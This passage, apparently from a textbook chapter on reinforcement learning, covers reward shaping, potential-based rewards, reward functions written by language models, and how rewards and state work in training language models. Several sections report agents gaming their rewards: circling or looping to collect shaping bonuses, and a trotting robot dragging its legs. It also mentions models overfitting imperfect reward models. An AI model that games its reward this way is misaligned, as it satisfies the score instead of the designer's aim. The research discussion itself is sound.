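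Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, instead keeps preferences that depend on the past and works out how much of the past the state must include in problems with a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same physical situation, the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any identical next step. Haskell proves that merging histories this way gives the smallest memory that still allows calculating the preference step by step. If the robot visited the plant four times a day and still had to water it exactly once, there would be eight possible histories by the last visit, which merging would reduce to three cases: no watering so far, one, or more than one.

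## Choosing rewards and observations to suit the designer's aim

A reward function defines the task, since the best policy is the one with the highest expected return, and it also guides the agent while it learns. A reward can define the task perfectly and still be a very bad guide. If the coffee robot earns 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else, its reward matches exactly what its owner wants. But a robot that begins by moving at random may never make a delivery, and until it does, every action earns 0, so it can't tell from the reward which actions are better.

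In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty on DoorKey-8×8, a small simulated grid in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. After 3,000 episodes with a reward only at the goal, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time. Agents that also received hand-designed rewards for progress succeeded every time.

Researchers call the use of extra rewards to guide learning *reward shaping*. The risk is that the extra rewards also change the task.

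### A bonus for riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. About half of each circle leads towards a distant goal, so the agent collected rewards on that half without being penalised on the other half.

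*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. A cyclist can be in any of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the final move to the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The table compares the total reward from the first position under three reward functions. The second adds 3 for each move between positions towards the goal, and the third also subtracts 3 for each move away.

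| Behaviour | Original reward | With bonus | With bonus and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ride straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| go forward and back once, then ride to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| go forward and back ten times, then ride to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the bonus alone, each trip forward and back adds 2 to the cyclist's score and subtracts 1. Since every extra trip gains 1, the cyclist does best by never arriving. With the penalty as well, every route scores exactly 9 more than it did originally, so the cyclist is encouraged to move forward and has as much reason to arrive as before.

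### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any guess at how good the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, γ is 1. Potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 for the four positions, and 0 for the goal, produce exactly the bonuses and penalties in the last column.

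To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over T steps, with the usual discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, as the critic's estimates did in the sum of TD errors. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing as T grows. For any policy, the new value of a state is therefore

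V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) does not depend on the policy, so every policy's value from s shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For example, a policy whose return was within 0.1 of the best is still within 0.1 of it.

The γ in the formula is easy to forget, but without it the agent can gain reward by moving back and forth. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two neighbouring squares have potentials of 0 and 10. Moving from the first square to the second earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back earns 0 − 10 = −10. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted by 0.9 and the loop is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If the designer used the plain difference in potential instead, the two moves would earn 10 and −10. The loop would then be worth 10 − 9 = 1 after discounting, and the agent could collect that amount again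 on every loop.

An agent can earn shaping reward by going around a loop, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the mistaken claim that it never does. If every state has a potential of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, every step earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, even when the agent stands still. The agent gains nothing by standing still, though, because any other action would earn the same 1. For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a discounted task that never ends.

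In tasks that end, the potential of every final state must also be zero, a rule that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Marek Grześ. In the example with potentials of −10, an agent that stays in the game forever collects 1 on every step, worth 10 in total. An agent that finishes immediately has to receive the same 10, and it does if the final state's potential is 0, since 0 − (−10) = 10. If that potential were −10, the last step would earn only 1, and agents would earn more by putting off finishing.

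Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of bonus for transitions is safe in every environment. Another bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to know something about that environment to be sure.

### A good potential and a bad one

The most helpful potential is the best achievable value of each state. In the earlier example of a monkey reaching for food, these values are the trained adaptive critic's predictions. If the designer uses them as potentials, each correct movement earns 0 and dropping the food earns −0.19. These rewards equal the critic's TD errors, because r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the TD error formula with Φ in place of V. The monkey can now act perfectly by avoiding immediate losses, without looking ahead.

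Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards based on a potential function Φ makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial value estimates for each state are higher by Φ(s). This kind of shaping therefore acts as an initial guess about values, and experience gradually corrects its errors.

A designer who knew the true values would not need to train an agent, so in practice potentials are rough estimates. For a grid on which moves succeed 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues set each square's potential to minus its distance from the goal in squares, divided by 0.8. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gets its potential from a model that evaluates images. If the model's estimate for a state is wrong, the agent may learn more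 slowly, but the best policies don't change. This holds even if the potential changes during training.

However, the theorem does not cover how an agent learns. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the only gap in a line of lava. The agents had no memory and saw only the seven-by-seven area near them. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no task reward. The researchers compared four rewards, with ten training runs for each.

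| Extra reward | Final success | Early episodes that ended in lava | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 23% | 1 |
| potential from straight-line distance to the goal | 61% | 53% | 3 |
| potential from shortest path around the lava | 93% | 29% | 0 |
| bonus for moving closer, no penalty for moving away | 0% | 8% | 10 |

The last row shows the same problem as the bicycle example. A round trip between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and repeating it forever is worth up to about 2 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. The agents learned to loop, and they did the same on a second task with walls instead of lava.

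The shortest-path potential helped because the agents' main difficulty was finding the gap, which this potential leads them through. It also gives them information they cannot see, since the researchers computed it from the full map. The straight-line potential often points at the lava. It did not clearly change how fast the agents learned, and the difference in final success between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

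Both potentials led to more deaths early in training because of the rule that final states have a potential of 0. Lava counts as a final state, while every other square short of the goal has a negative potential. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal earns about 0.5 immediately by stepping into the lava, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. The shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best plan, but an agent early in training has not yet learned what it gives up by dying.

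A safe potential can also make learning worse. On the task with walls, when agents saw only a five-by-five area of squares, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while every run without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small bonus a negative potential gives for standing still. They added a constant to the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

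### Rewards chosen by their results

Potential-based shaping treats the designer's original reward as the definition of the task and protects it. Singh and colleagues dropped that requirement. They judge a reward function only by what an agent achieves after learning from it, using a separate measure called *fitness*:

r* = arg max over r of E_env E_h [F(h)]

In the formula, h is the history of one agent's whole life as it learns from reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The formula averages fitness over many lives and over the environments the agent might face. The *optimal reward function r** is the candidate with the highest average. F is reproductive success in nature and the designer's objective in engineering.

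One candidate reward function rewards the agent for each gain in fitness as it occurs, for example by giving 1 for each meal if fitness is the number of meals. Singh and colleagues call this a *fitness-based reward*. Because it is always among the candidates, the optimal reward function can by definition never do worse. Only an experiment can show whether the optimal function does better, and what it rewards.

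#### The boxes experiment

The first experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid, where barriers with gaps separate four rooms. Two of the four corners each hold a box, which gives six possible environments. The agent can move, open a box, or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat then because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it full for one step, after which it is hungry again.

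The agent used Q-learning. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a reward between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. None depended on the agent's location.

In the *constant condition*, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the *step condition*, it lived for 20,000 steps and closed boxes held food only in the second half, so nothing the agent did in the first half could add to its fitness. The table gives the best rewards for the step condition.

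| Situation | Best reward function | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward function rewards eating, but it also gives a hungry agent 0.04 more for opening a box than for doing anything else. In the first half of its life, an agent with this reward repeatedly opens boxes even though they are empty, so it learns where they are and how to reach them before the food arrives. An agent whose reward depends only on eating gets −0.01 at every step of the first half, so it has no reason to learn about the boxes. In the constant condition, the best reward function rewards opening boxes even more clearly, giving 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box compared with 0.3 or 0.7 for a meal.

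In both conditions, agents with the best reward function ate more over their lives than agents with the best reward function that rewarded only eating. They learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, which works better than waiting because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. With some reward functions that rewarded opening boxes too much, agents kept both boxes open even longer but had too little time left to eat.

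The small penalties for hunger matter too. A reward of 0 for being hungry, instead of −0.01, gives the same optimal policy, because adding a constant is harmless. Yet agents with a reward of 0 did far worse than agents with the best reward function. With a small penalty on every step, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than untried ones, so it keeps trying new ones.

The search could build in a primary reward for opening boxes because that helps in all six environments, but each agent still had to learn where its own boxes were.

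### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

With unlimited time and a state that had the Markov property, the agent in the boxes experiment could have learned the best policy from a reward given only for eating, but its life was too short. The agent in the second experiment had a different limitation, which more time would not have overcome.

A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three short corridors. There is one worm at a time, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird sees a worm only when it is on the same square. It learns a model of its environment from experience and always follows the best plan under that model. But the model treats the bird's current observation as a complete state, so it predicts worms in places where the bird has found them before, even if the bird has just looked there.

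Singh and colleagues searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently. The best was

r = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action that the bird last took ten steps ago earns 0.89, about six times as much as a worm. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps.

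| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| eating alone | 1.1 |
| none (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| best mixture | 408.7 |

The bird got the fewest worms when it was rewarded only for worms, because it settled on a plan based on its faulty model and rarely departed from that plan. The reward for novelty made the bird check one corridor after another for its whole life, whatever its model predicted.

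A potential-based bonus could not have done this, because it leaves the best plan under the bird's model unchanged, and that plan was the problem. A limited learner needs a reward that changes which policy it calculates to be best, so that the policy it reaches serves the designer's aim better. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument about people by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the world would do best to care only about its number of descendants, but caring about food and sex as well has evolutionary value for an agent that lacks that understanding.

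The designer could also help the bird by improving its state. If the state recorded which corridors the bird had checked since its last meal, the bird's model could predict the next worm as accurately as possible. Once the bird had explored enough to learn that model, it would do well with a reward only for eating and would no longer need a special reward to make up for a poor state.

### Rewards written by language models

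Trying 54,000 reward functions is practical only when training is very cheap. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, put the cost of testing one reward on a realistic robot or power grid at several hours, since each test means training a new policy. They state the *reward design problem*, which Sorg and colleagues formulated in 2010, as

R* = arg max over R of F(A(R))

A(R) is the policy that a fixed learning algorithm produces from reward function R, and F scores that policy by the task's own measure, such as the success rate. This equation adapts the one by Singh and colleagues to a single environment, and it scores the trained policy rather than the agent's whole lifetime.

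Early searches for reward functions mutated formulas at random. Around 2023, systems such as Text2Reward and Eureka began using a language model to write the reward function as a program. Eureka generates a batch of programs, trains an agent with each, and gives the language model statistics on the best one so that it can write an improved batch. Later systems kept a population of programs, as in REvolve, or a branching tree of them, as in RF-Agent. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) points out that the language model in such systems has to infer which incentive caused a failure, and gives the model direct measurements of the agents' preferences between actions.

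Many of these searches waste most of their evidence. Li and colleagues examined a tree search on seven robot-hand tasks and found that 77% of its 684 reward programs neither beat the best program so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Their own system lets a language-model agent consult the record of all attempts, including failures. On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, its average success rate was 29.9% higher than the average for five earlier methods that tested the same number of programs, though a comparison with the best of the five would have been more demanding.

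Language models also make familiar mistakes when they write reward functions. Wang and colleagues describe one generated reward for DoorKey-8×8 that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect it and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Other generated programs represented the environment incorrectly, for instance by confusing the codes for different actions. To catch such errors, Wang and colleagues ran a short trial with each reward function and told the language model what seemed to be wrong, for up to three rounds of revision. A high reward with a low success rate, for example, suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses instead of doing the task. The table gives final success rates on four grid tasks.

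| Task | No extra reward | First attempt | After revision | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revised rewards helped greatly on the first two tasks, which require an agent to complete several steps in order. On the last two, agents did best with no extra reward.

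The improvement seems to come more from general advice than from the diagnosis. When the researchers gave the language model only the trial's numbers and asked for a better reward, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When they added a standard list of common mistakes, without saying which one had occurred, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%. In another test, with three language models, the first prompt already contained the list, and revision then gave no statistically reliable improvement on either task.

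Wang and colleagues note that these generated rewards don't have to take the potential-based form, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A bonus that the agent can collect only once stops it from circling back for more, but can still change which policy is best.

### Searching for observations and rewards together

All of these systems change the reward and leave the observations alone, so they would have had to help the bird without giving it a memory. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, search for both at once. They define an *interface* as a pair (φ, R), where φ turns the full state of a simulator into the agent's observation and R is the reward function. φ does the job of the input function I in the diagram of Kaelbling and colleagues. The aim is to find

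(φ*, R*) = arg max over φ, R of E[F(π)]

where π is the policy that results from training with φ and R, and F is its success rate.

Their system, LIMEN, prompts a language model to write φ and R as two short programs. LIMEN trains agents with them, usually from three random starting points, and records the average success rate. It then picks an earlier pair and prompts the language model to improve it, providing the best pairs so far and recent failures as guidance. To keep the search from settling on one design too early, LIMEN saves the best pair for each combination of observation size and reward complexity. Each search tests 30 pairs. The researchers then retrained agents with the winning pair from ten new starting points and got these results.

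| Task | What the agent has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | pick up a particular object on a grid | 99% |
| Medium | place one object next to another | 99% |
| Hard | complete a series of steps across several rooms | 85% |
| Panda | keep a robot arm's tip within 2 cm, on average, of a moving target | 45% |
| Go1 | keep a four-legged robot upright and in place despite pushes | 48% |

With the original observations and a reward only for success, agents failed on everything except the easy task. Jaswal and colleagues also ran searches that changed only the reward or only the observations. When only the reward could change, agents succeeded 19% of the time on the medium task and 1% on the hard one. They still received the original observation, a list of the contents of nearby squares, and even a carefully staged reward could not compensate for its limitations. The successful observation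 programs calculated information such as the direction and distance from the agent to an object.

Agents failed completely on the robot arm when only the observation could be changed. They already had the information they needed, so better observations could not help. They almost never tracked the target well enough to earn a reward, and so had too little reward to learn from.

The joint search did not always do best. On the easy task, changing only the observation gave 100%, and on the medium task it reached 99% during the search, so a new reward added nothing there. On the robot arm, changing only the reward gave 70%, compared with 45% from the joint search. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search made the observation too complicated. LIMEN does tend to include too much, and once produced an observation with 174 numbers for the easy task. The results therefore support searching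 over both the reward and the observation when nobody knows which one is causing the problem, though a designer who does know may do better to change only that one.

The main results also come from one search per task. Ten rounds of retraining show how reliably agents learn from a given interface, but not how reliably LIMEN finds a good one. Jaswal and colleagues repeated the search five times on each of the three grid tasks, but not on the two robot tasks. Every search found a good interface for the easy and medium grid tasks. On the hard task, two searches reached 76% and 69% and the other three stayed below 10%, so the 85% in the table comes from a lucky search. The winning pair for the robot arm scored 67% during the search but only 45% on retraining, a common result of picking the highest of 30 noisy scores.

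The comparison with unguided attempts is more convincing. When the language model wrote 30 pairs for each task without any feedback, their average success was 2.1% on the medium task and 0.8% on the hard one, and even the best of the 30 fell far short of LIMEN's. On the four-legged robot, revision changed the structure of the reward. An early program rewarded the robot for staying in place only while it was upright. A later one also rewarded it for this while it was off balance, which gave it an incentive to recover. With this change and some improvements to the observations, success rose from 32% to 55%.

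LIMEN's observation programs can read anything in the simulator, including exact positions that a real robot would have to estimate. LIMEN's search, like every other search in this section, also depends on a measure of success that somebody has already written down.

### When success is hard to write down

Some aims are easier to recognise than to define. If a designer wants a four-legged robot to trot but rewards it for moving forward, it can earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) use a language model that can interpret video to watch each trained robot and describe what looks wrong. The next reward program can build on any earlier one, so the search can return to a partly successful gait if a change makes things worse.

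A video model rated how well the final behaviour matched the request across seven simulated tasks. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best of five earlier methods. These ratings may favour ROOT, because feedback from a video model had guided its search. ROOT's advantage was smaller when people compared pairs of results. They preferred ROOT's 51–63% of the time.

Different measures of success can also rank the same robots differently. When Sadikoglu and colleagues asked for a sideways crab-like crawl, the video model gave ROOT 4.44 and Text2Reward 2.72, but a score based on when the feet touched the ground put Text2Reward ahead, 65% to 48%. A designer searching for a reward would therefore pick a different winner depending on which measure they used.

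## State and reward in the training of language models

In *pre-training*, a language model first learns, without any reward, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Murphy classes this as a form of imitation. Developers can then train the model on example replies written by people, but good examples are expensive, and people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

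### One token at a time

In the most detailed version of the mapping, the network is the policy, each token is an action, and the state is all the text so far. For example, if the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model replies "It is 408", the state just before it writes "408" is the prompt followed by "It is".

| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is 17 × 24? | It | 0 |
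| 2 | What is 17 × 24? It | is | 0 |
| 3 | What is 17 × 24? It is | 408 | 0 |
| 4 | What is 17 × 24? It is 408 | end the reply | 1 |

The transition only appends the new token:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ followed by aₜ

The designer knows this rule exactly, and all the randomness comes from the policy. The state has the Markov property because it is the whole history. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, with a reward of 0 until the reply ends and then a score between 0 and 1 for the whole reply. It does not discount rewards, so the value of a partial reply is the average score of its possible endings. If the model completes "It is" correctly seven times out of ten, that text has a value of 0.7. A training program can also return to any state by giving the network the same text again, which is impossible for a robot in a real building.

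Tools make the problem harder because the environment then has a state of its own, such as the files on a disk. A model that works as an agent may write a command, which another program runs, and the result is added to the text as an observation. If the agent lists a folder and a colleague then deletes one of the files, the text still contains the old list. The text is then the agent state but not the environment state, and the problem is partially observable. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two, c for the preceding tokens and s for the environment's state. Some actions, such as sending an email, also have permanent effects that restoring an earlier version of the text can't undo.

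### Tokens, replies and turns

Researchers can also treat a whole reply as one action. With a single prompt and a single reply, the problem is a *contextual bandit*, in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and gets a reward. *SeeUPO* (2026) contrasts this with multi-turn tasks, where each reply is one step of an ordinary MDP. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains models by having them play games against themselves, also treats each turn as a step.

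Suppose a task takes three turns of 500 tokens each and gives a reward only at the end. It has 1,500 steps if a step is a token and three if a step is a turn. The network produces the same text and earns the same average score either way. But at the first step, a discount factor of 0.99 per turn multiplies the final reward by 0.98, while 0.99 per token multiplies it by about 0.0000003. With the per-token discount, doing the same work in 69 fewer tokens would double the return, so the agent would have a strong incentive to be brief. The choice of step therefore changes the task unless the designer adjusts the discount to match.

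The choice of step also changes what a value network has to learn. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that a token-level state grows by one token at a time within a reply but by a whole block of outside text between replies, which adds noise to the value estimates. *Let It Flow* (2025) objects to tokens as steps because most of them have no effect outside the model. Treating the entire task as one action would hide the separate decisions inside it, so the paper ends each step at a tool call or at the completion of the task. *Agent-R1* (2025) likewise records each interaction as a separate step, which allows a reward after each one as well as at the end.

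The meaning of "state" varies between these papers. In *SPIRAL* it is the complete context, such as a game position or a conversation so far, whereas *SeeUPO* describes it as the state of the environment. The two are the same in noughts and crosses, where the whole board is visible, but not for an agent that works on a company's computers.

### Context as the agent's state

A model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. The limit can be large. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training on sequences of up to one million tokens. But long contexts take more computation, and long tasks can still exceed the limit, so developers need a state-update function, a rule for what to keep.

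*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the previous generation, gives two such rules for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In ordinary conversation, the system deletes earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, but it keeps all of the reasoning when the model is using tools. The version before that deleted reasoning at each new message in both cases, so an agent had to work out again where it was in a problem.

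Another approach is *compaction*, in which the model summarises its own context. In *CompactionRL* (2026), this happens when the remaining space falls below a threshold. The model writes down the goal, what it has done, important observations, unresolved errors and likely next steps. It then continues with

new context = summary + the most recent part of the interaction

A summary can lose information that matters. Suppose an agent repairing a website tries a fix that breaks the login page, undoes it, and later writes only "the login page still needs work". The summary would be the same if the agent had never tried the fix, so the agent may try it again. Two histories with different values now share a state. Repeated compaction adds to the risk because each summary is made from the previous summary and whatever came after it. If a necessary detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction,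 it has only a 59% chance of surviving five.

Summaries can also add errors. If the agent guessed that the database was at fault, it may record the guess as a fact in its summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a method that checks whether each entry comes from the environment's output or from memory that has already passed the check, and removes reasoning that comes from neither.

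Compaction makes the policy part of the state update, because the policy writes the summary, token by token, and the summary becomes part of the next state. Training can therefore improve the state update with the same reward that trains the policy's other actions. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the effect of one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries, so success at the end is weak evidence of which summary helped. To address this, it adds a second learning signal that evaluates each compaction directly.

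### Where the scores come from

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human feedback, automatic checks and written rubrics. Human feedback is the oldest of these in the training of chatbots. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra network on top, learns to give each reply a number that agrees with their choices. The *Bradley–Terry model* connects the numbers to the choices:

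Pr(reply 1 preferred to reply 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the reward model gives two replies rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first reply is 73%. Training minimises −log of the probability given to the choice the person made. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first reply and 1.31 if they chose the second, so less probable choices change the reward model more.

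Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. The formula also uses one reward scale for everybody. Suppose three people rank three replies, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts a 50% chance for every comparison.

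Mathematics and programming often allow a simpler critic. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs tests on the code, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, became the best-known early example of training a model to reason this way. Its reward was based on the outcome, not the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by luck received the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning. A *process reward model* also scores intermediate steps, but Murphy notes that it is typically harder to learn.

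For open-ended tasks, a developer can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge whether a reply meets each one. A rubric for a question about painkillers might give 3 points for stating the maximum dose, 2 for mentioning when to see a doctor, and 1 for being brief. A reply that meets the first and last criteria earns 4 out of 6 points, for a reward of 0.67. The reward depends heavily on how well the judge applies the rubric.

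DeepSeek-V4's developers used rule-based checks and tests for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, they replaced the older kind of reward model with a judge that reasons in text, guided by rubrics. The judge is the model being trained, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. According to the DeepSeek-V4 report, this arrangement produces robust scores with only a small set of human annotations. It also puts part of the critic inside the agent, since the same weights do both jobs. The rubrics and annotations still come from outside, which keeps the standard from drifting along with the model it judges.

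A reward model and a value network are both learned functions that turn text into a number, but the reward model is the critic that supplies reward, and the value network is an adaptive critic.

### The penalty for drifting

A model that trains too hard on an imperfect reward can overfit to it. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective for a prompt x and reply y is

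J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over replies from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises J has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

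| β | Chance of the right answer under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

With β = 0.5, the best policy scores 0.41. A policy that always gives the right answer scores 1 − 0.5 × log 5 = 0.195, slightly less than the unchanged reference model's 0.2.

Mathematically, the penalty is part of the task because it changes which policy is best. But it does not fit the standard model neatly. An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action, while this penalty also depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the same reply can receive a larger penalty after training than before. An ordinary discounted MDP also always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the best policy here is random and gives the wrong answer 35% of the time when β is 0.5.

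The penalty's purpose makes it part of the learning method. No designer wants 35% wrong answers, and the finished model is usually tested on its score without the penalty. The penalty guards against a faulty reward, and some recent work omits it. Wen and colleagues, for example, leave it out of their training loss.

Their loss does contain *clipping*, a device from the algorithm PPO that is easily confused with the penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, from its value when the model produced the sample. This limits the speed of learning, but many small updates can still take the policy a long way because the comparison model changes with every new batch. The penalty instead pulls the policy back towards a fixed model.

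The formula for π* can also be solved for the reward, which equals β log(π*/π_ref) up to a constant for each prompt. In the example with β = 0.5, this gives 0.59 for the right answer and −0.41 for the wrong one, which differ by 1, as the original rewards do. *Direct preference optimization*, introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Murphy notes that its main limitation is that it can learn only from comparisons and cannot use a reward from an answer checker.

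### Four answers, with and without a value network

PPO in its original form trains a value network next to the policy, which takes about twice the time and memory. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and for the specialist models behind V4, compares several answers to the same question instead. For an answer with score R, the *advantage*, which determines how far training raises or lowers the answer's probability, is

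advantage = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model gives four answers, which score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5. The table also shows two variants, Dr GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the other three.

| Answer | Score | GRPO | Dr GRPO | RLOO |
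|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| D | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.67 |

In this example GRPO and Dr GRPO differ only in scale, but they weight questions differently when the questions vary in difficulty. GRPO gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is small for those questions. If the scores were 1, 1, 1 and 0, GRPO would assign −1.73 to the wrong answer and Dr GRPO would assign −0.75. If all four answers had the same score, every difference from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

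GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If answer B sets the problem up correctly and then makes an arithmetic slip, GRPO lowers the probability of the correct set-up as much as that of the slip. A value network could score the two steps differently. Suppose its estimate is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.8 after the set-up and 0.1 after the slip, and the final score is 0. With no discounting and no reward before the end, the temporal-difference errors are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1. They add up to −0.5, the same as B's advantage under Dr GRPO, but the slip now gets most of the penalty.

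PPO can mix the two approaches with a number λ between 0 and 1. With δ for each change in value, the advantage of a step is

δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the set-up gets +0.3. With λ = 1, it gets −0.5, because everything that happened afterwards counts in full and the value network serves only as a baseline. According to Wen and colleagues, group-relative methods dominate training on tasks with checkable results, and a wave of recent methods has brought back value networks, but still with λ at or near 1. Developers have not trusted the networks' predictions enough to do without the final score.

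Wen and colleagues set λ to 0 for some problems. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write mathematical proofs, with rewards from another language model acting as judge. Qwen3-4B also served as its own value network, prompted to rate partial proofs from 0 to 1. Once these ratings proved accurate on a problem, training used them to compare sixteen continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each, mostly without waiting for finished proofs. The method passed GRPO's best test score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and peaked at 20.6%.

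The accuracy check was essential. In a version that trusted the ratings on every problem as soon as they were accurate on average, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten training steps, while a comparable run with the check reached 15.3%. This fits the earlier point that wrong predictions do the most harm when an algorithm learns from them in place of actual results. However, the check requires going through the same problems repeatedly, which is impractical when developers have plenty of new ones.

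### A reward that never enters the text

While the model wrote answer A, its input was the question and the part of A it had already written. The score came later and went to the training program, which changed the weights in proportion to

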